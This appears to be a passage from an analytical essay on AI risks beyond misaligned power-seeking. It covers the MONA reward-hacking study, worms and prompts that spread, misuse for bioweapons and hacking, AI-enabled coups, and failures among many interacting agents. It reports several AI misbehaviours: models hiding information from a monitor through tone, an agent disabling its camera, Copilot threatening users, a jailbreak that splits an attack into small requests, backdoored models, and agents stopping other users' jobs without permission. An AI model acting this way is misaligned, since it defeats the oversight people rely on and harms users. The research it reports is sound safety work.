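Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tried to use myopia as a safeguard against reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers would not want. They were especially concerned with hacks in which an early step sets up a later one. Their method trains the agent only on the reward for its current step. A purely short-sighted agent would often be useless, so an overseer adds a second reward for how promising the step looks for the future. The agent can then carry out long projects, but the foresight comes from the overseer's judgement rather than from which actions later turned out to score well.

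*MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking* tested MONA in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but trivially easy tests, followed by bad code that passed. The model trained with MONA earned a lower score in training but wrote better code, judged by tests it had never seen.

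In the second, a language model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Ordinary training produced a model that hid the nationality from a monitor by encoding it in the summary's tone. It described a Welsh applicant favourably and an English applicant with identical finances with suspicion. The MONA model performed about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

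The third setting was a small grid on which an agent pushed a box into a hole. A camera monitored the hole and ended the episode once a box went in. An agent with a horizon of one step did the task as intended, but one with a long enough horizon pushed one box in front of the camera and then collected the reward for two. This agent planned ahead on its grid but had no notion of people or of what the camera was for, so it disabled its own oversight without any strategic awareness. In a more important system, the same behaviour could remove the warning that people need to correct a fault.

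MONA can't prevent a hack that takes only one step, such as flattering a user or misleading the overseer who gives the approval. It also stops working if the approval depends on results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what a frozen copy of the model decided after reading the summary, the agent again learned to covertly signal nationality through its tone. The results on population-based training suggest a related problem outside the laboratory. If a company trains many systems with MONA and keeps whichever brings in the most revenue, that choice selects for long-run outcomes even though the training did not.

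MONA can also make a system less capable. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that baffled experts and later turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would probably never produce such a move, because no overseer would have approved of it in advance. They don't recommend the method for current systems because they consider the risks too small to justify the lost capability. Even later, a developer whose rivals use longer horizons would have a commercial reason not to use it.

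### Copying without a plan

Computer worms are the clearest case of software that spreads without planning. A worm looks for computers with a particular security flaw, uses the flaw to get in and starts a copy of itself, which does the same. In January 2003 a worm called Slammer reached about 90% of the vulnerable machines on the internet within ten minutes, too fast for anyone to intervene. Its spread ended because only about 75,000 machines had the flaw, network operators blocked its traffic, and restarting a computer removed the worm, which existed only in memory. WannaCry spread to more than 200,000 computers in 2017, until a security researcher registered a web address that the program checked before running, which turned out to shut it down.

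Prompts can spread too, usually with human help. In February 2024 a Reddit user found that a certain question made Microsoft's chatbot Copilot call itself SupremacyAGI and demand worship. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* reports that the prompt quickly went viral and that Copilot threatened users who objected with torture and death. People shared the prompt because the answers were alarming or funny, so the most outrageous versions had the best chance of spreading, even though Copilot had no plan to spread them. Microsoft fixed the problem within days, which was easy because it controlled the service every user depended on. It could not have done the same for a model that people had downloaded and were running on their own machines.

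Some prompts need less help to spread. In 2024 the security researchers Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi wrote a prompt that made an AI email assistant copy it into replies, which could then infect the recipients' assistants. They named it Morris II, after the 1988 Morris worm, and tested it only in a system they had built for the purpose.

A persona can also last longer because people are attached to it. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, users who missed its warm manner complained so loudly that the company restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI retired the model in early 2026. Users' attachment delayed the correction by months, even though GPT-4o did nothing to save itself.

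None of these copying processes has come close to an existential catastrophe, partly because the copies hardly varied. Every copy of Slammer relied on the same flaw, so one patch stopped them all. Pathogens are harder to control because they mutate. A program that used a language model to rewrite itself would also vary. Each attempt to remove it would favour the versions hardest to remove, even if no version had survival as a goal.

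Such a program would still have to find new security flaws faster than defenders could close them. Random changes to code nearly always break it, so relying on them would probably be too slow. A program that succeeded by studying its targets and choosing its changes would have advanced hacking ability and would be planning. If its plans also accounted for how defenders would affect its access, it would be an APS system, and Carlsmith's argument would apply to it.

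## Capable tools directed by people

A program that cannot plan can still be used in a well-planned attack if a person does the planning. A person who wants to rule a country already makes plans and understands what power would do for them. Such people usually lack capability, which a tool could supply.

### Splitting capability from planning

The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI realizes that people might switch it off and that their bodies contain atoms it could use, so it kills them. This AI is an APS system with a bad objective.

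Bostrom's story also works if a person does the planning. Suppose the owner of a paperclip company has a system that outperforms every expert at engineering, hacking and persuasion, but does only the task in front of it. When she asks for a better machine, it designs one and stops. But she wants to control much more than the paperclip market. She asks for a way into a rival's computers, and later for a letter that will win over a regulator. She decides what to attempt and when to wait, hides the system from the authorities, and spends her profits on running more copies. If she gets far enough, nearly everyone else loses control of the future, as in the original story, even though the system never modelled what the letter was for.

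A government agency could do the same with far more money. The nearest real case is Stuxnet, a program that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran around 2009 and 2010, and that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. People chose the target, studied the plant and spent years writing code that would damage that equipment and little else. Software can therefore carry out a strategic attack without any planning or agency of its own. But the comparison with an AI tool is imperfect, because human experts supplied Stuxnet's capability as well as the planning, and few governments employ such experts. An AI tool would supply that capability to anyone who could direct it.

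The paperclip owner also breaks an assumption of the correction argument, because she has power and uses it to protect the system. Other people then have to stop a person rather than software, which they have much more experience doing. Police, courts, competitors and foreign governments all restrain ambitious people. Because every strategic decision goes through her, she can direct only as many copies of the system as she can keep track of. If she hires helpers, one of them may report her.

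To cause an existential catastrophe, someone like this would have to kill nearly everyone or take permanent control. The evidence for the two is quite different.

### Chemical and biological weapons

In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported an experiment with their drug-discovery software, which normally searches for useful molecules and avoids toxic ones. The software had no goals and no model of what a weapon is for, but when the researchers had it look for toxic molecules instead, it proposed about 40,000 molecules in under six hours, including known nerve agents and new compounds that it predicted would be more poisonous.

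The researchers only made predictions about the molecules and did not synthesize any of them. Design has also not been the main obstacle to chemical attacks, since chemists have known how to make nerve agents for decades. Although the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained chemists and a lot of money, its 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo underground killed 14 people, which was a terrible crime but far from a global catastrophe.

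Pathogens are a greater concern because they spread. Biologists now use many AI tools trained on protein or DNA sequences to design new proteins or predict what a mutation will do. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes an earlier project in which RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience rated 57 leading tools on their potential for misuse. They rated 13 "Red", meaning high concern, and eight of those were fully open source. A Red rating is a judgement about what a tool might contribute, and doesn't show that anyone could cause a pandemic with it.

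Biological AI models have far fewer safeguards than chatbots. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found safeguards on 95% of notable frontier language models but on only 1.4% of the other notable biological models. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that filtering the training data of open protein models is an effective safeguard, but that further training may undo it. Filtering may therefore offer little protection against a determined user.

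A would-be attacker also has to do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help with that. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, gave them a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts for eight weeks, and assigned them tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one used in gene therapy. Half the participants could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

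Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is well within chance. People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of those without it, and they got further through most of the individual steps. But the models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

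The models may still have helped. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group to finish, but so few people in either group did that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no benefit and a slight harm, but a fivefold improvement is very unlikely.

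A real attempt would be harder than the trial in some ways, because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project. But they were also novices working alone with models from the summer of 2025. A trained biologist might get more out of the same models, and newer models make fewer mistakes. Automation could also remove some of the manual work. In three laboratory experiments, OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote scripts that a robot used to correctly assemble pieces of DNA.

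AI companies have acted on the possibility of harm without waiting for proof. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, several of them released models with stronger safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for substantially helping people with a basic technical education, though it did rule out the higher threshold of substantially helping moderately resourced state weapons programmes. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial could later use Opus 4, and it had no large effect when novices used it. That result doesn't make the precaution unreasonable, because Anthropic had to decide before the trial began and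 a wrong guess could have caused great harm.

According to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the same international review finds substantial uncertainty about how much these capabilities raise the real-world risk, because practical barriers to making the weapons remain. That seems right. There is good evidence that AI can help with parts of the work, fairly weak evidence that it has yet made an attack much more likely, and almost no evidence that an attack would lead to the end of civilisation.

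### Seizing power with obedient machines

Someone who wants to take over a country normally needs many other people to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to run the ministries, and engineers have to keep the power on. Any of them can refuse or warn somebody. The men who tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 included the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

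Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this need for cooperation. They describe three ways it might happen:

- **Open loyalty.** A head of state or military commander replaces human staff with AI systems that obey only that person. If robots make up most of the army, nobody has to persuade soldiers to fire on a crowd.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone at an AI company trains a model to serve them while it appears to serve its customers. The army then buys the model, tests it and puts it in charge of weapons without knowing whom it will obey in a crisis.
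- **Exclusive access.** A few people control AI that is much better than anyone else's at hacking, persuasion, strategy or weapons design, and use it to build up power until they can take the rest by force.

There is some experimental evidence that a model's secret loyalty could survive safety training. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained language models to write insecure code whenever the prompt gave a certain year, and ordinary safety training failed to remove the behaviour. However, hiding a harmful response to one cue is much easier than hiding a lasting plan to help a particular person take over a state.

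Nobody has yet carried out such a coup, and no country could currently run its army without people. The argument is about AI that can do most of the work of soldiers, officials and engineers. The risk depends heavily on how governments introduce such systems. If a government replaces staff gradually, buys from several suppliers and requires its systems to refuse unlawful orders, a plotter still has to win over or defeat many independent parties. Davidson and colleagues recommend measures of this kind, along with audits for secret loyalties. If a government replaced staff suddenly or relied on a single supplier, far fewer people would be in a position to refuse.

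Designing military AI to refuse unlawful orders would also make it harder to control when it is wrong about the law, which is why many safety researchers want AI to accept human instructions. Reliable obedience makes AI less likely to take power for itself, but more useful to a person who wants to take power. This danger arises when the machine does what its commander wants, unlike an accident in which a weapon hits the wrong target.

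Preventing misaligned power-seeking would not automatically prevent misuse. Robots that a dictator orders for a coup are PS-aligned if they carry it out as designed, because their designers intended them to seize power.

### Whether a person with a tool is an APS system

Carlsmith counts his automated chief executive as a single APS system even though none of its programs plans on its own. One could naturally count the paperclip owner and her software the same way, since together they have advanced capability, make plans and understand power. His argument may therefore already cover them.

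This is partly right. A combination of people and tools can do much the same things whether the planning happens in a brain or on a chip. But counting people as parts of the system would change every premise of Carlsmith's argument. Governments and large companies with computers would already be APS systems, so the premise that such systems become possible would be certain instead of 65% likely. The premise about how hard it is to build systems that don't seek unintended power would become a question about how to make people trustworthy, which machine-learning research would not answer.

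The harm would also still fall outside the argument, which covers only power-seeking the designers did not intend. When the owner uses her software to break into a rival's network, the software does what she built it to do, so calling her and the software one system does not raise his probability estimate.

An AI directed by people would also require a different response from an APS system acting on its own. A government can arrest the person directing the AI, seize her computers or cut off her access to the model. A group that plans with an AI has to exchange messages, move money and acquire equipment, all of which investigators can look for. An APS system that deceives its developers might leave no such evidence. But someone who hands most of the planning to the AI needs fewer accomplices and leaves less for investigators to intercept.

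### Ordinary dual-use risk and the chance of recovery

A sceptic may see nothing new in the misuse of AI, since nuclear technology, biology and computing can also do great harm when misused. People who disagree usually say that AI covers many fields at once, costs very little to copy and keeps improving. A single language model can help with propaganda, hacking and chemistry.

Easy copying matters a lot in hacking, which happens entirely on computers. AISI found that the recent open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. A company can monitor and ban users of its own service, but not people who run a model on their own machines. Defenders can also copy models and use them to find software flaws before attackers do. Copying matters less in biology, because a copied model doesn't give anyone a laboratory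 or practical skill, as the novices' trial shows.

The sceptic has a reasonable point about novelty, since much of what governments know about controlling dangerous materials and catching criminals will apply to AI as well. But a familiar risk can still be large, whether it is classed as AI safety or ordinary security policy, and Carlsmith deliberately left this one out of his 5% estimate.

A more serious doubt is whether misuse could cause an existential catastrophe at all. In February 2025 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) led senior leaders through a fictional pandemic that extremists had engineered with AI's help. According to NTI's *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*, the scenario had more than 850 million cases and 60 million deaths. That would be among the worst disasters in history, but it would kill less than 1% of the world's population. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed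 a larger share, perhaps 50 million people out of fewer than two billion, and civilisation recovered.

An existential pandemic would have to be far deadlier and reach nearly everyone, including people who had isolated themselves. Very few people would want to cause one, because it would probably kill them and everyone they care about. Terrorists and governments nearly always want something that requires survivors, such as territory, concessions or a new regime. Aum Shinrikyo was an exception, since it expected an apocalypse and tried to bring it about. But each further requirement makes it less likely that the same people will have the motive, skill and tools.

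A seizure of power is different because the person responsible wants it to last. Past dictatorships have ended when rulers died, their supporters abandoned them, or other countries defeated them, as when Tanzania's army drove out Idi Amin in 1979. An army of obedient machines would not abandon its ruler, and could go on enforcing a dead ruler's instructions. But other countries could still defeat the regime unless it controlled the whole world or had an overwhelming advantage over all of them. Seizing one state is therefore well short of an existential catastrophe, however bad it is for the people who live there.

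Even a permanent world dictatorship might not be as bad as an AI takeover, which Carlsmith is 95% confident would be an existential catastrophe. A human ruler might share more of other people's values or eventually give some power back, but might also be cruel. The probability that a human takeover would be an existential catastrophe could reasonably be lower than 95%, but it is hard to see why it would be close to zero, since nearly everyone would have lost any say in their future.

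### Tools that plan for themselves

This section started with tools that supply capability while a person does the planning. This description fit most language models a few years ago, but it fits the best hacking systems much less well now, which supports the objection that the most dangerous tools will be agents anyway.

In September 2025 hackers used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, to attack technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. People still made the strategic decisions, but according to Homeland Security Newswire's *AI-enabled Intrusions* (2025), they did as little as 10 to 20% of the work, and the AI did the rest. The hackers seem to have got past the model's safeguards by splitting the attack into small requests that each looked harmless.

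AISI's tests show how quickly the remaining part shrank. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network. AISI estimated that the attack would take a person about 20 hours, and the model finished it in three of ten attempts. In December AISI published results from a much harder network called Zero Energy, which has strong defences and no planted route for an attacker to find. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

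AISI gave the models a goal, to gain administrative control of the research part of the network, but no instructions for reaching it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how they formed hypotheses about the defences, tested them with experiments, combined what they had learned from different machines and built their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours and $168 per run. The models were planning by any reasonable definition, including Garfinkel's stricter one, because they worked out new ways to reach a goal. They also kept track of which kinds of access would give them control over more of the network, so they had at least a narrow form of strategic awareness.

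The result doesn't mean that these models can break into any organisation. AISI had switched off their safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a configuration error gave the models more access at the start than the designers had intended. The network was also small and had no real users. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report on separate tests by the security company Irregular, found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre noted that Zero Energy may be better protected than many real company networks. He thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies without human help.

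Developers have started to treat planning as part of the danger. OpenAI classes a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. A tool that meets the second criterion can do much of the planning that the paperclip owner did.

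For hacking, the objection is largely correct. Some systems are both highly capable tools and capable planners, contrary to the expectation that such tools would arrive many years before such planners. This makes the tool an APS system, but it doesn't change who is responsible for the attack. If a criminal tells an Astra-class model to take over a hospital's network and the model obeys, it gains power because a person wanted it to, so Carlsmith's argument still doesn't cover the harm. It is less clear whether the argument covers cases where a criminal tricks a model that its developers had trained to refuse. The developers didn't intend the break-in, but the model may have complied because of what it knew about the request rather than because of its objectives.

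Biological design tools, such as programs that predict the effect of a mutation, still have no goals to pursue, but planning agents can operate them. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes agents that combine planning and memory with specialised biological tools and carry out complex work by themselves. A person using such an agent could supply little more than the aim. The novices' trial did not test how much this kind of agent would help.

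## Rapid interactions among many AI systems

AI systems can do harm together even when each one works as its owner intended and nobody misuses any of them. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used simple programs to price the same biology textbook. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other seller's, to be slightly cheaper. The other set its price at about 1.27 times the first seller's, perhaps because its owner had no copy and planned to buy the cheaper one if an order came in. Each rule was reasonable on its own, but together they raised the price by about 27% each round, until it reached almost $24 million.

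*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) mentions the textbook as a harmless example of a problem that could become serious as AI agents spread. The paper divides the failures of interacting AI systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

Miscoordination happens among systems that share a goal. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. The two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Conflict happens when goals differ and the systems miss an outcome that would have been better for some of them and worse for none. In a test called GovSim, groups of language models shared a resource such as a fishing lake, and even the most advanced of 15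 models used it up nearly half the time. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, as when competing sellers all keep their prices high.

Hammond and colleagues also list conditions that make these failures more likely. Of these, feedback can leave people the least time to react. It occurs when systems respond to changes they caused themselves.

### How feedback enlarges a shock

Suppose 100 trading programs each sell 2 units of a share for every 1% fall in its price, and each unit sold lowers the price by 0.004%. If bad news lowers the price by 1%, the programs sell 200 units, which lowers it by another 0.8%. They respond to that fall by selling 160 more units, which lowers it by 0.64%, and so on. The total fall is

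1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5%.

The feedback factor, 0.8, is the number of programs multiplied by the units each sells per 1% fall in price and by the effect of each unit sold on the price. The final fall depends heavily on how close this factor is to 1.

| Programs | Feedback factor | Final fall after a 1% shock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.008 | 1.008% |
| 100 | 0.8 | 5% |
| 120 | 0.96 | 25% |
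| 150 | 1.2 | No limit in this model |

With 150 programs, each round of selling is larger than the one before. After nine rounds the price is down by about 26%, and it keeps falling until the programs have nothing left to sell or someone else starts buying. No program has changed, and a regulator who tested any one of them alone would see a 1% shock grow to 1.008% and have no reason to object.

Real markets have buyers who step in when a share looks cheap, and they lower the feedback factor if they act in time. If the programs react within a millisecond, a buyer who needs a minute to decide has no effect on the first 60,000 rounds.

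### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. The Dow Jones index fell by about 9% and then recovered much of the loss, all within about 36 minutes. The official account is CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the two US agencies that regulate futures and shares.

On May 6, 2010, the market was already nervous about Greek government debt when an investor who wanted protection against a fall in share prices decided to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 index. The investor used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. Posner's *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash* cites a newspaper account that put the sale at $4.1 billion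 and said it took 20 minutes, when one of that size would usually take five hours. News reports named the seller as the fund manager Waddell & Reed. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) notes that the regulators mentioned only a "large fundamental investor" and that the company said it had not meant to disrupt the market.

The link to trading volume created a feedback loop. High-frequency trading firms, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This raised the volume without adding buyers who wanted to keep the contracts, and the higher volume made the original program sell faster. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the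 program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. In that time all long-term sellers together sold about 80,000, while long-term buyers bought only about 50,000.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. FIA, the futures industry's trade association, explains that traders can submit new orders during such a pause, and that the exchange matches these with the sell orders already waiting. Prices stabilised and then rose. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with the recovery. The company has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the timing supports its claim. The pause stopped the fall, which removing the original selling program might not have done, since that program kept selling until 2:51 while prices were rising.

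The pause didn't cover individual shares, where buyers had also started to disappear at about 2:45. Many firms had switched off their trading programs, and some sell orders were filled at placeholder bids of a penny, which nobody had expected to use. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades whose prices were at least 60% away from those a few minutes earlier.

Researchers still disagree about how much each factor contributed. Hammond and colleagues cite later work finding that high-frequency programs made the crash worse but did not cause it. In 2016, a London trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty to manipulating the E-Mini market with orders he intended to cancel, including on the day of the crash. No account requires any of the programs to have planned a crash or sought power.

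### High prices without an agreement

In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues published a simulation of a market in which Q-learning programs set prices. Each program saw the prices from the previous round and learned by trial and error which price earned it the most. The programs could not send messages, and nobody had told them to cooperate. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, they usually settled on prices that gave them 70 to 90% of the extra profit a monopoly would have made. If the researchers forced one program to cut its price, its rival cut prices too, and both then gradually raised them again, which made undercutting unprofitable.

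Evidence of the same effect comes from German petrol stations, which began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that profit margins rose by an average of 9% at stations that adopted an algorithm and had local competitors. Where a town or neighbourhood had just two stations, margins rose by 28% if both adopted an algorithm and did not change if only one did. Better forecasting is a poor explanation for this pattern, because it should also have helped a station that adopted alone. But the researchers had to infer from price movements which stations had adopted an algorithm, so this evidence is less direct than the simulation's.

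In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices in a market like Calvano's, with instructions to maximise long-run profit. The agents were charging well above the competitive price within a few hundred rounds, rather than hundreds of thousands. Their written reasoning often mentioned a wish to avoid a price war. A reminder that lower prices usually bring more sales made them charge less, though still above the competitive price. A seller could therefore unintentionally push up prices across a market through the wording of its instructions.

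High petrol prices are far from catastrophic, but they show how long interacting algorithms can do harm before anyone responds. Nothing crashes, so no safeguard switches on, and customers can't easily tell whether a price rose because of two algorithms or because of higher costs. Competition law mostly depends on there being an agreement, and Hammond and colleagues warn that it may not apply when programs reach the same result without one.

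### Teams of agents

Agents that use language models can divide up work and discuss problems, which might prevent many of these failures. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) tested this by comparing single agents with teams that ran on the same model.

In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients should receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because catching that many cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to decide how many missed cases to accept to save money. In the basic team, a manager divided the work among eight coders, who couldn't talk to one another.

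Teams of Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, built programs whose catch rate was 59 percentage points lower than that of programs built by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but 5 points or less for two weaker models. This pattern did not hold on a second task, in which the agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer can't predict how a team will do on a task from how the model behaves on its own or from how a team did on another task.

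Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for someone else. The teams tested the finished program less often, so they found fewer failures, and they were less likely to fix the ones they found. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, but much less of the gap in the news task. Group chats and reviews of each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one coder responsible for the whole program's safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements.

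The study covers only Anthropic's models, and the impossible goals make the failures look worse than they were. A team that missed more sepsis cases also spent less, which was the other thing it had been told to do. Still, the single agents chose more cautiously when given the same instructions.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that work for different people and share a scarce resource. They built 77 scenarios in four settings and compared teams of these agents with a coordinator, meaning a single agent that served everyone. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result, compared with 30% for a team whose agents could message one another and 7% for a team without messages.

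Larger teams often did worse because most of their agents did nothing. As teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents instead stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a measure of total output would have rewarded it.

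Messages also arrived too late. In a setting where agents placed group orders or booked trips, one user had a special request. The agent that placed the order nearly always received the request, but it had the message in view at checkout only about half to two-thirds of the time. Making one agent the leader didn't help here, although it had helped with the computing budget. When a rule blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% of the Opus 5 runs that had previously failed succeeded, compared with 45% when the researchers reran them without the rule.

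Another problem is that copies of the same model tend to make the same choice. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that had to spread themselves across shared work. Groups using the model Sol completed 6.00 of eight jobs on average. The average rose to 7.25 when each agent was given a different number, and so a reason to act differently from the others, but fell to 5.12 when all nine were given the same number. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents and people received the same traffic warning and chose a route. Of the 240 people, 129 had an average journey of under an hour, but none of the agents did.

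These failures are mostly minor, and the researchers found ways to reduce many of them. But the remedies differed between settings, and each required someone with authority over all the agents. Paliskara and colleagues note that there may be no one with that authority when agents from different companies interact in a shared system.

### When the whole is an APS system

A collection of simple programs can together form an APS system, as in Carlsmith's example of an automated chief executive. Someone designs that system to plan, but Carlsmith thinks modular systems could also come to behave like agents without anyone intending it.

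The engineer Eric Drexler drew a more hopeful conclusion from modular AI in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He expected advanced AI to arrive as a large collection of services, each doing a limited task with limited time and resources. One service might design a bridge, another look for flaws in the design, and a third estimate the cost. Drexler argued that such services could together do anything people want from a superintelligent agent, including research on better AI, while people chose the goals and decided which plans to carry out. Developers would then have little need to build a single agent with goals of its own.

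Carlsmith accepts that people could do some of the tasks in a modular system and that this might be a useful check, but he expects pressure to replace them as the machines become faster. He also notes that a person's involvement makes no difference if it doesn't affect what the system does. For example, an official who approves every plan within two seconds makes the system no safer than a program that does the same.

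Hammond and colleagues give a simple example of two limited parts producing long-term planning. In a common type of reinforcement learning, a short-sighted component, the actor, chooses each action, and a second, the critic, only estimates how well things will go from there. Training the actor on the critic's estimates produces a system that pursues distant rewards. Limits on each service therefore don't guarantee the same limits on the whole system, though Drexler could reply that developers decide which services to connect.

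One way to tell whether a collection of programs is a planner is to see how it responds to obstacles. If a new law blocks the automated chief executive's plan, its programs will propose another plan that leads to high earnings. Treating it as a planner therefore predicts its behaviour well, which is Carlsmith's standard for planning. The automated chief executive is an APS system even though it is made up of separate programs, so Carlsmith's argument already covers it.

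The programs in the Flash Crash fail this test. When the exchange stopped trading for five seconds, they did not collectively find another way to push prices down, because they were not aiming for low prices. The Flash Crash was a real exception to the APS framing, as are the trading programs in the worked example. Calvano's pricing programs are probably an exception too, although they look more like a planner because they punish price cuts as a cartel would. If the market changed in a way they had not encountered before, they would have to learn new habits by trial and error, and nothing in the pair could work out in advance how to keep prices high.

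Teams of language-model agents are harder to classify because the members may be APS systems themselves. The sepsis teams included capable planners, but patients went untreated partly because nobody checked the finished program. No agent gained or kept power as a result, so Carlsmith's argument does not cover the harm, even if every agent that contributed to it meets his definition. The case would be different if agents worked together to get around a restriction, as OpenAI's agents did in the July 2026 break-in.

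The distinction also affects what would reduce the risk. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, has argued that the field should concentrate on relations between many people and many AI systems. Carlsmith disagrees, and says he would feel substantially better if people could reliably make a single system do what its designers intend. That would remove most of the danger his argument describes, but it would not reduce the risk from the 150 trading programs, because they already do what their designers intended.

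### Circuit breakers in markets and elsewhere

The success of the five-second pause suggests a general remedy of stopping the machines automatically when something moves too fast. In financial markets, this safeguard is called a circuit breaker. After 2010, US regulators introduced price limits for individual shares and tightened the rules for halting the whole market. Market-wide halts interrupted trading on four days in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, and the market kept functioning.

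Circuit breakers can also make a crash worse. In early 2016 China introduced one that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Investors seem to have rushed to sell before trading stopped, the market closed early twice in four days, and the regulator abandoned the rule. A pause on one exchange can shift the disruption to others. Euromoney's *FX comment* reports that regulators suspected this in the Flash Crash, because the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading while other exchanges did not. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but could be too short after major news.

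Even so, stock markets are about the easiest place to use a circuit breaker. The exchange can see every order and has the authority to stop trading, nobody dies if it does, and it can cancel the worst trades afterwards. People trying to stop a failure that spread beyond markets might have none of these advantages.

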